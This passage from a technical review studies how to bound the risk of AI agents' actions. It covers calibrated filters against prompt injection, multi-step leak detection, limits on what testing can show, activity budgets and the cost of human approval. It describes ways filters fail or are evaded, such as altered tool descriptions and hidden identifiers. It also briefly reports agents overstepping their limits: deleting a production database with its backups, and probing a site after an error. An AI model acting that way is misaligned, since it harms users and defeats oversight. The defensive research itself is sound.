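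This also happened in practice. On recorded runs of GPT-4o from AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, a filter with an overall budget of 10% let the attacker determine 10.5% of targets. On InjecAgent, another benchmark, a filter with the same budget let through every attacked target, although its overall violation rate was only 2.9%.

Rahman and colleagues instead calibrate a separate threshold for each role. Their score measures how much more closely an argument resembles the untrusted text than it resembles the user's request. Targets were common enough in the logs to support a 1% budget. Credentials were too rare, with at most 22 examples in any calibration set, so the researchers pooled them with targets and commands. The bound then applies to the pool as a whole, so credentials alone could still exceed it.

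In replays of recorded runs from six models, attacks succeeded in 39.7% of cases without a defence and in none with separate thresholds. But the filter blocked or changed 30.6% of harmless arguments. Task success fell from 35.1% to 9.9% when the filter rejected every flagged call, and to 25.2% when it replaced flagged values with trusted ones. A simplified version of PACT, the argument-tracking system described earlier, blocked or changed only 6.6% of harmless arguments, but 2.1% of attacks succeeded. Its task success was 27.2% with rejection and 32.3% with replacement. As in the Tether experiment, these are replays, so a live agent might complete more tasks.

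Separating the roles did more for safety than the conformal correction. When the researchers tested fixed thresholds on eight new combinations of attacks and models, separate thresholds met a 2% budget for targets every time, with or without the correction. The correction helped when the researchers recalibrated on the new data, raising the share of tests within budget from 89.4% to 97.5%.

A bound can also hold because the filter blocks nearly everything. When the researchers removed the attacker's exact wording from the text used to compute the score, the score was worse than random guessing at recognizing attacked targets. After recalibration, the violation rate was 0.04%, but the filter interfered with 84% of harmless arguments.

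The violation rate also depends on how common attacks are, because it counts arguments nobody attacked. In the recorded runs, attackers attacked 85% to 94% of targets. If they had attacked only 1%, a 1% budget would have held even if every attack had succeeded. An operator can avoid this by calibrating only on attacked arguments, which bounds the share of attacks that succeed.

### Harm that builds up over several steps

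Some harm comes from a combination of actions rather than from any single action or argument. In an example from Yu and colleagues, an agent reads a private certificate, copies part of it into a note and later emails the note to an outsider. A filter that looks only at the email may miss the leak. Averaging over steps also hides harm. If every 20-step task contains one harmful action, only 5% of steps are harmful.

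Their method, CARB, instead limits the share of tasks in which harm occurs before the filter stops the agent. Steps within a task may depend on each other in any way, because only whole tasks have to be exchangeable. A version called G-CARB also selects which earlier steps are used to compute the risk score. It links steps that share file names, account numbers or exact text, and keeps those on a path from private data to the proposed action.

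Yu and colleagues tested the method on 984 recorded AgentDojo runs from each of two Qwen models with 14 billion parameters. They split the runs at random 200 times, each time calibrating on one half and testing on the other. Without a filter, harm occurred in 13.3% of Qwen2.5's runs and 22.5% of Qwen3's. With a filter calibrated to keep the rate of harmful steps below 5%, Qwen2.5's rate was 2.7%, but harm still occurred in 13.3% of its runs, the same as without a filter.

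With a 5% budget for whole tasks, G-CARB reduced harm to 3.5% of runs for Qwen2.5 and 4.1% for Qwen3. It did so by stopping about 52% of Qwen2.5's runs and 99% of Qwen3's.

G-CARB let Qwen2.5 complete about ten percentage points more tasks than a filter that scored the full history. A filter that kept the same number of randomly chosen steps did about as well, so tracing the data wasn't what helped. With that filter, Qwen2.5 completed 16.8% of tasks, compared with 43.6% without a filter, and Qwen3 completed 0.2%. Any private data in the history raises this particular score, so dropping steps at random also reduces false alarms.

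Tracing did help in a constructed test with 80 leaks and 240 similar but harmless runs. All the filters stopped every leak. G-CARB stopped none of the harmless runs, while the full-history filter stopped a third of them and the random filter stopped two thirds. In a related test that hid both the data identifiers and the exact text, G-CARB missed every leak.

The replays are valid only if the filter gives the agent no feedback before ending the run. If the filter warns the agent or allows a retry, the agent's later actions may differ from those in the logs, and the operator needs new logs recorded with those warnings or retries in place.

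### A bound that holds at every moment

The methods described so far set a threshold once, but companies often update a model while people are using it. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) considers a hospital whose question-answering model is retrained every week. An automatic checker tests each answer against rules, such as those on dosage, and the contract limits the share of released answers that fail. The hospital wants its own answers to stay within this limit at every moment, so a guarantee that holds only on average over many hospitals wouldn't be enough.

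Their method runs a betting game for each of 15 candidate confidence thresholds. Each game starts with a stake of 1, and every answer that the threshold would release multiplies the stake by

1 + bα if the answer passes the check, or 1 − b(1 − α) if it fails,

where b is the size of the bet. With α = 5% and b = 0.5, a pass multiplies the stake by 1.025 and a failure by 0.525. If the true failure rate is at or above the budget, the stake can't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. Reaching 20 takes 122 passes in a row, and each failure costs about 26 more. The actual bar is higher, because the method tests 15 thresholds at once, and the size of the bet adapts to the results. The system uses the loosest threshold that has reached the bar, and releases nothing until one does.

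Khosravi and Huo prove that, with a chosen confidence, the failure rate among released answers stays below the budget plus a margin at all times. The margin shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of released answers, so the bound is weakest at the start. The proof assumes that retraining happens only between answers, that lower confidence never means a lower failure rate, and that any drift in the failure rate stays within a known limit. The checker also has to grade the answers that the system withholds. The method is most useful when the checker's results arrive later, because with immediate results the hospital could withhold every answer that fails.

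In tests on eight sets of medical, legal, financial, scientific and mathematical questions, the failure rate stayed within the budget in all 480 simulated streams. At the budgets Khosravi and Huo highlight, which range from 5% to 25%, the system released between 28.9% and 71.7% of answers, and 52.7% on average. The failure rate also stayed within the budget in 100 streams from five further tests, in which the researchers retrained the model as they went and the system released at least half of the answers.

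They then rearranged the questions into 16 deliberately difficult orders. The system again stayed within the budget in all 160 streams, but it released no answers for 9 of the 16 orders. They nevertheless state in the abstract that the method avoided total refusal in every setting.

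## How small a risk can testing establish, and how should it be shared out?

With n recorded tasks, conformal risk control can't guarantee a risk below 1/(n + 1), and ordinary testing has a similar limit. These limits matter because an agent that takes many actions for many users needs a very low risk per action.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent completes n independent test tasks without causing harm. If its true chance of harm per task is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the tester can rule out any p that gives a clean record a probability below 5%. The largest p that remains satisfies

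(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p, taking logarithms gives np ≈ ln 20 ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Testing 300 tasks without a failure gives a bound of 1%, and a bound of one in a million requires about three million tasks without a failure. A single failure among the n tasks raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

Like the conformal bounds, this bound covers only the agent that was tested and tasks from the same source as the test tasks. So, strictly speaking, a developer who updates the language model has a new agent with no test record.

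### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this calculation to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate, would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet.

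Ten years later, Waymo has driven almost the first of these distances. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Human drivers have 0.21 such crashes per million miles. These crashes are far more common than deaths alone, so evidence about them accumulates sooner. But Waymo collected this evidence after removing the driver, so it couldn't have used it to decide whether to do so.

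Software agents are easier to test because a developer can run many copies at once. If a simulated task costs ten cents, three million tasks cost $300,000. A bound of one in a billion would still take three billion tasks, at a cost of $300 million, and the bound would apply to the simulation rather than the real world.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, made the general argument about software. They assume that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate, and that the tester starts with no opinion about that rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is then

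t₀ / (t₀ + t).

So a system that has run for some time without failure has only a 50% chance of running that long again without failing. For an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, the tester would first have to observe a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years.

Fixing faults during testing brings diminishing returns. In one command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, leaving those that rarely cause one. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to gain confidence in the repaired program is to run it for a long time again.

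*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a system-safety mailing list, objects that Kalra and Paddock consider only a car's mileage. Developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence they already have.

Prior confidence can greatly reduce the number of tests needed, but the reduction depends on assumptions that are hard to justify. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that an action filter fails once in a million tasks. If the only alternative is a failure rate of one in a thousand, 3,000 tests without a failure raise their confidence to 99.4%. If the alternative is one in 100,000, the same tests leave it at about 90%, because a filter with either failure rate would probably pass them all.

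Littlewood and Strigini doubt that engineers can justify strong enough prior beliefs. If a development method has succeeded in all of its first ten projects, and there is no other evidence about it, the chance that it fails on the next one is still 1 in 12. Combining several kinds of evidence supports somewhat stronger claims, but they think it cannot support a claim close to one failure in a billion hours.

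### Getting more from fewer tests

A tester who knows which cases are dangerous can test only those, and so needs fewer tests. Suppose the folder agent can lose live files only when a folder contains a junction, and 2% of folders do. A bound of one in a million per deletion then requires a bound of one in 20,000 for folders with junctions. That takes 60,000 tests without a failure on such folders, instead of three million on the usual mix of folders. The bound is still sound, provided that the 2% is right and no other kind of folder is dangerous.

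Extrapolation needs fewer samples, but its result isn't guaranteed to be correct. A developer can often calculate the probability that a language model will produce a particular harmful output for each prompt, even if the model never produces it during the test. The developer can then look for a pattern in the highest probabilities and extrapolate it to a larger number of prompts.

Suppose that among 10,000 test prompts, the riskiest has a 10⁻⁴ chance of a harmful response, the tenth riskiest 10⁻⁵ and the hundredth 10⁻⁶. Sampling one response per prompt would almost certainly reveal no harm, and the rule of three would then give an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴ per prompt. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of ten million prompts would have a 10% chance of a harmful response, and the developer should expect about 1.7 harmful responses across all ten million. The extrapolation therefore gives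 useful warning of rare, risky prompts, and its estimate of the average risk is far lower than counting failures could support.

But the pattern may not continue. If one prompt in a million contains a phrase that always triggers the harmful response, the test set has a 99% chance of missing it. Ten million prompts would include about ten with that phrase, so the true number of harmful responses would be nearly 12 rather than 1.7. Littlewood and Strigini warn that software failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events, so engineers can't assume that behaviour changes smoothly from one input to the next. Extrapolation is also harder for an agent than for a single response, because many sequences of actions can lead to the same harm.

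### How risk adds up over a task

The folder agent's risk of 0.1% per deletion, which comes to about 9.5% over 100 independent deletions, reaches about 63% over 1,000.

To set a limit for the whole task, an operator can use the union bound. If Aᵢ is the event that action i causes harm, then

Pr(A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ) ≤ Pr(A₁) + Pr(A₂) + … + Pr(Aₙ).

This holds whether or not the events are independent, because the sum counts cases with several harmful actions more than once and omits none. If the operator splits a 1% budget evenly over 1,000 actions, each action is allowed a 0.001% risk. If the operator knew the actions were independent, this would rise only to 0.001005%. But as with the 50 merged files, the true risk may be far below the bound if failures tend to happen together.

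An even split is rarely the best one. If 990 of the actions only read files and can't cause harm, the operator can allow each of the other ten a 0.1% risk. If an agent runs indefinitely, any fixed daily allowance eventually adds up to more than the lifetime budget. The operator could instead allow half the budget on the first day, a quarter on the second and so on, but by the tenth day the allowance is less than a thousandth of the total.

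Showing that the risk of one action is at most 0.001% takes 300,000 trials without a failure. The operator could instead use the same number of actions to test 300 complete tasks of 1,000 actions each, which bounds the risk of the whole task directly, however that risk is distributed among its actions.

An operator testing several tools also has to divide the allowed chance of error among them. If the operator tests each of ten tools at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one of the ten bounds is false may be as high as 50%. For 95% confidence in all ten bounds together, each tool needs to be tested at 99.5%, which raises the number of clean trials per tool from about 3/p to 5.3/p.

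### Budgets for a user and a fleet

The same arithmetic applies to the people who use an agent. Suppose each user gives it 1,000 tasks a year, and the operator wants at most a 1% chance of any harm.

| What the 1% covers | Tasks | Risk allowed per task | Clean test tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task | 1 | 1% | 300 |
| One user for a year | 1,000 | 0.001% | 300,000 |
| 100,000 users for a year | 100 million | 10⁻¹⁰ | 30 billion |

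No operator could run 30 billion realistic tests, so a company with many users may have to plan for some incidents instead. At a risk of one in 10,000 per task, this fleet would have an average of 10,000 incidents a year. That average also holds whether or not incidents are independent, but it doesn't show whether they would be spread over the year or mostly happen on one day because of a faulty update.

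### How aviation supports a figure of one in a billion

In civil aviation, a catastrophic failure condition is one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), each such condition should have an average probability of about 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour. The limits for less severe failures are about 10⁻⁷ for hazardous ones, which may kill a small number of people, and 10⁻⁵ for major ones, which may cause injuries.

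The figure of 10⁻⁹ came from dividing up a total risk budget. When British regulators certified Concorde, they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of these to the aircraft's systems. That gave a budget of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all catastrophic system failures together. Analysing every hazard to check the total was impractical, so the regulators assumed at most 100 such failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

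Littlewood and Strigini report that a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. They consider this rate a reasonable requirement because an aircraft has many critical systems.

The evidence that an aircraft meets the figure comes mainly from its design, since nobody tests one for a billion hours. The FAA requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it is, so a catastrophe normally takes several failures at once. Manufacturers use backup systems, keep systems apart so that one failure doesn't cause another, and look for causes that could make several systems fail together, such as fire or a shared maintenance error. They can then calculate the probability of a combination of failures from the failure rates of the parts. The FAA treats the result as a supplement to engineering judgment, and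 a calculated 10⁻⁹ isn't enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

This reasoning works less well for software. Two programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so multiplying their failure rates understates the risk. The avionics software standards that Littlewood and Strigini discuss therefore set no numerical limit on software errors and rely on good development practice. They also cite British guidance for nuclear plants, which never allowed designers to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 tests without a failure can support that figure, and separate safety mechanisms have to provide the rest of the protection.

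For AI agents, the rule about single failures may be more useful than the number. A coding agent at the company PocketOS deleted the production database and every backup. PocketOS's setup would have failed the rule without any calculation of probabilities. A backup the agent could not delete would have satisfied the rule for this hazard.

### RATION: a budget for activity

The methods for agents described so far mostly leave the operator to choose a risk budget. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, October 2026) proposes deriving numerical limits from the user's request and records of similar tasks. It builds on a 2004 report in which JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, proposed granting access to information according to how much risk is acceptable. *RATION*'s general scheme assigns a risk to each action, keeps a running total and compares it with a threshold.

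RATION keeps three separate totals: tool calls, tool calls that change data or contact an outside party, and tokens (the units of text the model processes). It doesn't estimate probabilities of harm, so deleting a database counts the same as editing a calendar entry, apart from any difference in tokens.

Before a task begins, a language model assigns the request to a category, such as "report delivery". Each category has a list of permitted tools and a threshold for each total, normally the 95th percentile of earlier harmless runs. About 5% of those runs therefore exceed any given threshold, and by the union bound up to 15% exceed at least one.

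The language model also extracts any limits stated in the request. For example, "Email the report to alice@example.org, using at most two messages" sets the recipient and the maximum number of emails. Ordinary code then checks each call and blocks any that breaks a stated limit or uses a tool that isn't on the list. If a call would exceed one of the three thresholds, the code holds it back once, asks the agent to reconsider, and multiplies that threshold by 1.5. The thresholds slow an agent down but don't cap what it can do, because an agent that keeps insisting can pass the check repeatedly. After ten interventions, the threshold is 58 times the original.

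Du and colleagues tested RATION against prompt injections on four benchmarks. They used GPT-5.4 on DTap, which covers 14 kinds of work, and GPT-4.1 on the other three. They set the thresholds for each group of tasks using only the other groups.

| Benchmark | Successful attacks: no defence / RATION | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% / 16.5% | 65.7% / 69.1% | 80.7% / 80.4% |
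| AgentDyn | 53.7% / 1.4% | 55.1% / 57.3% | 68.3% / 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% / 0.0% | 58.2% / 76.9% | 86.0% / 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% / 0.0% | 47.5% / 59.0% | 77.8% / 80.0% |

None of the 13 other defences compared with RATION had both a lower attack success rate and a higher completion rate under attack on any benchmark. But RATION's results on DTap varied widely around the average, and attacks still succeeded in 39.4% of medical cases and 35.3% of coding cases.

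Most of the protection came from the limits stated in requests. On AgentDyn, limits on single calls reduced the rate of successful attacks from 53.7% to 22.4%, and limits on totals, such as the number of emails, reduced it to 9.1%. The list of permitted tools reduced it to 5.9%, and the three activity thresholds to 1.4%. When there was no attack, the thresholds also lowered task completion from 70.0% to 63.3%. On DTap's telecom tasks, they didn't reduce successful attacks. Setting the thresholds at the 80th percentile or the highest recorded value, instead of the 95th percentile, changed the attack rate by less than half a percentage point on either set of tasks.

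When Du and colleagues optimized attacks against RATION on the telecom tasks, the success rate rose from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%. Every successful optimized attack relied on altered tool descriptions, which RATION assumes are trustworthy. Restoring the original descriptions reduced the rate to 1.2%, even after the researchers optimized the attacks again.

The researchers also tested RATION on harmless errors that can lead an agent to overstep its task. When a requested web page was missing, the undefended agent did something unsafe in 10 of 12 runs, such as probing other parts of the site. When a service refused requests because it had received too many, the undefended agent acted unsafely in 2 of 18 runs. With RATION, there were no unsafe runs in either test. Even if the runs are independent, such small samples only support upper bounds of 22% and 15% on the rate of unsafe runs with RATION,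 at 95% confidence.

The ASB result needs a similar correction. Du and colleagues report 0.0% with a margin of zero, but their formula always gives a zero margin when there are no failures. Their other margins imply about 400 attacked runs, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.75%. This bound applies only to attacks like those in the benchmark.

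## How much capability does each kind of limit cost?

Most limits reduce the useful work an agent does by some amount, as RATION's activity thresholds did. Researchers report this loss in different units, so the same loss can look small by one measure and large by another.

### Measures of lost capability

Task success is the share of tasks that the agent completes. Reward is the total points over a run, so an agent can get a high reward without completing any task. The share of actions forbidden depends only on the filter, while the rate of blocked proposals also depends on how often the agent tries something forbidden. The number of handovers measures how often the agent needs a person.

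These measures can't be converted into one another, because the effect of forbidding an action depends on whether the agent needs it to do the job. A filter that forbids one tool out of 600 makes a payments agent useless if that tool sends the payments. In Baheri and Wei's file-system sandbox, by contrast, the five shields forbade between 0% and 80.2% of state-action pairs, and a competent agent succeeded 99% of the time with each.

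The rate of blocked proposals is also a poor predictor of success. With the same shield, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model made 42.0 blocked proposals per 100 executed calls, and the 3-billion-parameter model made 43.4. But the smaller model never completed the task, with or without the shield, while the larger one succeeded far more often with the shield than without it.

Kolluri and colleagues combine success and handovers in one measure:

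TCR@k = (tasks completed with at most k approvals) / (all tasks).

TCR@0 counts only the tasks that the agent completes alone, and with no limit on k, TCR@k is ordinary task success. Kolluri and colleagues also report the total number of approvals, but only over completed tasks. An agent can lower that total by failing the tasks that need many approvals, so the total has to be read alongside TCR@k.

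### Three routes to the same goal

Suppose an agent can move a customer database to a new server by three routes. Engineers have proved that route A can't lose data. For the other two, they have only test results, which give an estimated chance of harm and the highest chance consistent with the data.

| Route | Success | Estimated harm | Highest possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0 | 0 |
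| B | 90% | 1% | 4% |
| C | 97% | 5% | 12% |

Without a limit, the agent would choose C. A worst-case limit leaves only A, which costs 27 percentage points of success.

A 2% cap on the estimated harm allows B and, some of the time, C. If the agent takes C with probability c and B otherwise, the estimated harm is 1% + 4% × c, which reaches the cap at c = 1/4. The success rate is then 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 97% = 91.75%.

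A robust limit applies the same cap to the highest possible values of harm. B alone is now too risky, but the agent can choose between A and B with equal probability, which keeps harm to at most 2% and gives a success rate of 80%. If the operator doesn't allow random choices, the agent must choose A.

| Limit | Best plan | Success | Best plan without randomizing | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | C | 97% | C | 97% |
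| 2% cap on estimates | ¾ B, ¼ C | 91.75% | B | 90% |
| 2% cap on highest values | ½ A, ½ B | 80% | A | 70% |
| Worst-case | A | 70% | A | 70% |

The success rate falls from 91.75% to 80% because the engineers don't know the exact probabilities, and more data can narrow this gap. If B caused harm in 6 of 600 independent trials, its estimated risk would still be 1%, but the upper bound at 95% confidence would be just below 2%. The robust limit would then allow B outright, with a success rate of 90%. More data wouldn't help under the worst-case limit, because B would still carry some risk no matter how precisely the engineers measured it.

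Tightening the cap on estimated harm also reduces success more at some levels than at others. Lowering the cap from 5% to 1% reduces success by 7 points, as the agent gives up C for B. Lowering it from 1% to zero reduces success by another 20 points, because A is a much worse substitute for B than B is for C.

### The price of robustness

Full worst-case protection can be needlessly expensive when harm requires many things to go wrong at once. Bertsimas and Sim (2004), in *The Price of Robustness*, consider a plan whose safety depends on n uncertain quantities, each within a known range around its expected value. A full worst-case calculation assumes that all n take their worst values together. Bertsimas and Sim instead protect the plan against any G of them doing so. If the quantities vary independently, and each is as likely to fall above its expected value as the same distance below it,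 the probability that the plan breaks its limit is at most

exp(−G² / 2n).

Suppose an agent copies 100 files to a disk that must not fill up. Each file should take 10 GB but may take up to 1 GB more or less. Covering the worst case requires 100 GB beyond the expected 1,000 GB. Covering 30 oversized files requires only 30 GB extra, and the chance of filling the disk is then at most exp(−900/200), or about 1.1%. The planner still does a worst-case calculation, but over a smaller set of possibilities, and the probabilistic guarantee follows from it.

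The reduction in spare room grows with the number of quantities. For 10,000 files, G = 300 gives the same 1.1%, so the agent needs 3% of the worst-case spare room instead of 30%.

Bertsimas, den Hertog and Pauphilet cite a similar bound, exp(−ρ²/2), for a set that limits the sum of the squared deviations to ρ². The deviations must be independent, bounded and zero on average, but they needn't be symmetric. With ρ = 3, the bound gives the same 1.1% and 30 GB for the 100 files.

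Both results assume independence. If a single compression setting makes all the files larger or all of them smaller, with equal probability, 30 GB is too little half the time. The method also gains nothing when the outcome depends on one event, such as whether a command deletes the only copy of a database. With n = 1, any protection short of the full worst case leaves the bound on the probability of failure above 60%. The method therefore suits limits on totals, such as disk space, spending or running time.

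### One figure for each method

The next table takes one result for each of the main methods described so far. Higher figures mean less lost capability.

| Method and test | Kind of limit | What the figure counts | Without limit | With limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical shield, power management | worst-case | actions left unchanged | 100% | 77.1% |
| Offline shield, power management | probabilistic, 5% cap | actions left unchanged | 100% | 84.8% |
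| FIDES, AgentDojo with o1 | worst-case | tasks completed | 81% | 62% |
| Tether, recorded coding runs | worst-case rules | harmless runs not stopped | 100% | 95.3% |
| Certified shield, file sandbox with Qwen2.5 7B | robust probabilistic | tasks completed | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| Bayesian filter, exploding bandit, small α | Bayesian bound | actions allowed | all | almost none |
| G-CARB, AgentDojo with Qwen2.5 14B | calibrated, 5% budget | runs not stopped | 100% | about 48% |
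| RATION, AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 | rules and activity budgets | tasks completed | 86.0% | 83.6% |

Only the two power-management rows share an agent, an environment and a measure. In those rows, accepting a 5% risk instead of none let the agent keep 7.7 percentage points more of its actions. FIDES and RATION share a benchmark and a measure, but they use different models and differ in the strength of their protection. The Tether and G-CARB figures come from replays rather than live runs. Some of the runs that G-CARB stopped would have caused harm, so stopping them wasn't a loss.

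The same limit can also reduce capability by very different amounts in different models. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports that CaMeL's own evaluation found losses of 3 to 32 percentage points across six model configurations.

### Why a filter can raise success

A filter can make an agent more successful if the forbidden action would have made the task fail anyway. In τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents, the simulated airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, including those the airline's written rules forbid. An agent that cancels a non-refundable booking gets no error message, but it fails the task because the final database is wrong. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) found that 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures were errors of this kind, which left the database wrong without any error message.

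In one experiment, four fixed checks blocked forbidden changes and returned the reason to the agent so that it could try something else. GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repetition with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. The stronger GPT-5.2 rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, in a test that was not repeated. Nearly all of GPT-4o mini's gain came from the check on cancellations, which was right all 161 times it intervened. Another check was right only 5% of the time. The checks added little in a simulated shop whose tools already block forbidden changes.

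A refusal helps only an agent that can recover from it. *The Verifier Tax* (2026), which tested two smaller open models on the original τ-bench, found much less benefit. The filter caught up to 94% of forbidden actions, but the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely in most settings and recovered from a refusal at best 21% of the time. The benefit also depends on whether the filter lets the agent continue after a refusal. The 3-billion-parameter model in Baheri and Wei's sandbox would not have improved if the filter had ended the run at the first forbidden proposal.

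Filters can also raise task completion under attack, since a hijacked agent often neglects the user's task. Yu, Kim and Choi's system, NOMOS, turns a written policy into fixed rules that ordinary code checks before each tool call. On AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, they compared it with Progent, which has a language model write new rules for each request.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
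|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

NOMOS lowers task completion by about 8 points without an attack and raises it by 2.5 points under attack, so it would increase the total number of completed tasks only if attackers targeted more than about 77% of tasks. For RATION, that threshold is about 11%, based on the AgentDojo figures in the previous section. An operator who also counts stolen money would accept either filter at much lower attack rates. The 8-point loss for NOMOS was measured on only 16 tasks, so it could be due to chance.

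Some of the lost capability comes from badly written rules rather than from the limit itself. For example, a language model translated the instruction to authenticate users before doing anything else into a rule that also blocked the authentication tools, so no conversation could start. Yu, Kim and Choi used automatic checks to find such faults. The checks repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed rules for an airline and 13% of those for a shop.

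### What human approval costs

Many operators require a person to approve risky actions. Microsoft's *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (August 2026) describes a year of experience with this approach in its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. The agent can read freely, needs approval for every change, and can't delete anything. Microsoft considers these limits safe but too blunt, because restarting a disposable test machine needs the same approval as restarting a critical one.

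An agent can make hundreds of tool calls during one incident. If a person has to approve every meaningful action, that person is still operating the system. Approving only the overall plan saves effort but leaves the later steps unchecked. Microsoft is therefore building a separate guard that scores each action by what it does, what it affects and the strength of the evidence for it. Low-risk actions would go ahead without approval. This would recover some autonomy, but the limit would then depend on the guard's scores. Microsoft gives no figures for the time approvals take or the delays they cause.

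The product also does not always require approval. Microsoft's *Run modes* documentation lists autonomous operation as the default for incident response plans and scheduled tasks, with human review as an option.

In simulations, requiring approval can appear to barely reduce an agent's capability. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested designs that tie each approval to an action's exact effect. With simulated approvers, the agent completed all 97 attack-free AgentDojo tasks and needed an average of 0.75 approvals per task. At that rate, a user who gives an agent 1,000 tasks a year would still have to answer about 750 requests.

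Real people answer such requests less reliably. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action separately, and another relied on a language model's review. The rest set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

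Standing rules reduced the number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting them. They also blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than separate approvals did. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of what the agent proposed. They had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. Each of the 35 participants faced 7 excessive actions, so about 60% of these actions went ahead. The 20.1-point difference implies that roughly 40% went ahead in the group that reviewed every action separately, so human approval was far from a hard limit even there.

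Frequent requests can also lead users to give up on approval altogether, so an operator who adds approvals to make a limit stricter may end up with no limit. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and 80 of them involved users who had switched to automatic approval. Another problem, found in 31 reports, was that requests showed a command but not its effect on the files.

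### Do worst-case limits always cost more?

A worst-case limit reduces an agent's capability at least as much as a probabilistic cap does, if both cover the same harm over the same horizon in the same model. Every strategy with zero risk also satisfies any cap above zero, so the best strategy under the cap is at least as good as the best one under the worst-case limit. The two are equally good when, for example, the safest route is also the most successful.

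That argument compares ideal strategies, but engineers have to choose between filters they can build. With an exact path check, the folder agent can delete all 100 test folders under a worst-case limit. Without the check, each deletion carries a 0.1% risk, so a 5% cap on the total risk allows only 51 deletions. The worst-case limit sacrifices less capability here because the check removes the danger, while the cap only limits the total risk. A probabilistic limit also needs evidence. Until the engineers have tested route B enough, a strict operator who doesn't allow random choices gets the same 70% from a robust cap as from a worst-case limit.

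How precisely a rule describes the task can affect an agent's capability more than whether the rule is absolute. Sapien has a language model write a small program of rules for each request, before the agent reads any outside data. For "Pay my Acme invoice", the rules require the agent to read the list of invoices first, pay only Acme, and pay the amount on the invoice. Ordinary code then enforces them. *Sapien* (2026) reports that each of four models, including Claude Opus 5, completed between 1 and 5 fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with these rules than without them. On 20 longer tasks from another benchmark, Toolathlon, the four models together completed 43 of 80 runs with the rules and 45 without them.

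A plain list of permitted tools lost slightly fewer tasks on AgentDojo, between 0 and 2, but it did worse than the detailed rules on those Toolathlon tasks with three of the four models. Listing a tool permits every use of it, so the language model often left out sensitive tools that the task turned out to need. Detailed rules could permit the same tool for only one recipient or file. They still blocked some legitimate work, for example when a request named the "London Luxury Hotel" and the database listed it as "London Luxury".

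Sapien reduces the agent's capability only slightly, but it does not block every attack. The researchers assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether Sapien's rules still allowed the attacker's goal. The rules blocked 93% to 95% of 949 attacks on AgentDojo, compared with 83% to 87% for the list of tools. On the full set of Toolathlon tasks, where the attacks used tools that the task itself required, the rules blocked only 65%.

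A yes-or-no rule that depends on uncertain facts can also reduce capability more than a probabilistic rule while protecting less. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* also tested a monitor that rounds probabilities to yes or no. On the problems about leaks in cryptographic software, only 22% of that monitor's blocks were justified with a risk threshold of 80%, and it caught only 14% of the violations with a threshold of 50%. The probabilistic monitor made no unjustified blocks and missed no violations on these problems. The rounded rule is not a worst-case limit, even though it looks absolute, because it relies on guesses that may be wrong.

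If an attacker can repeat a successful injection at will, allowing a small risk may preserve no more capability than a worst-case limit does, because a 2% cap on risk then rules out the same designs.

Changing the environment can reduce the capability lost to either kind of limit. If the agent first makes a backup that it can't delete, route B becomes reversible, and a failed move no longer loses data. A worst-case limit on permanent loss then allows B, and success rises from 70% to 90% without anyone estimating a probability.

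## When do the guarantees fail to apply?

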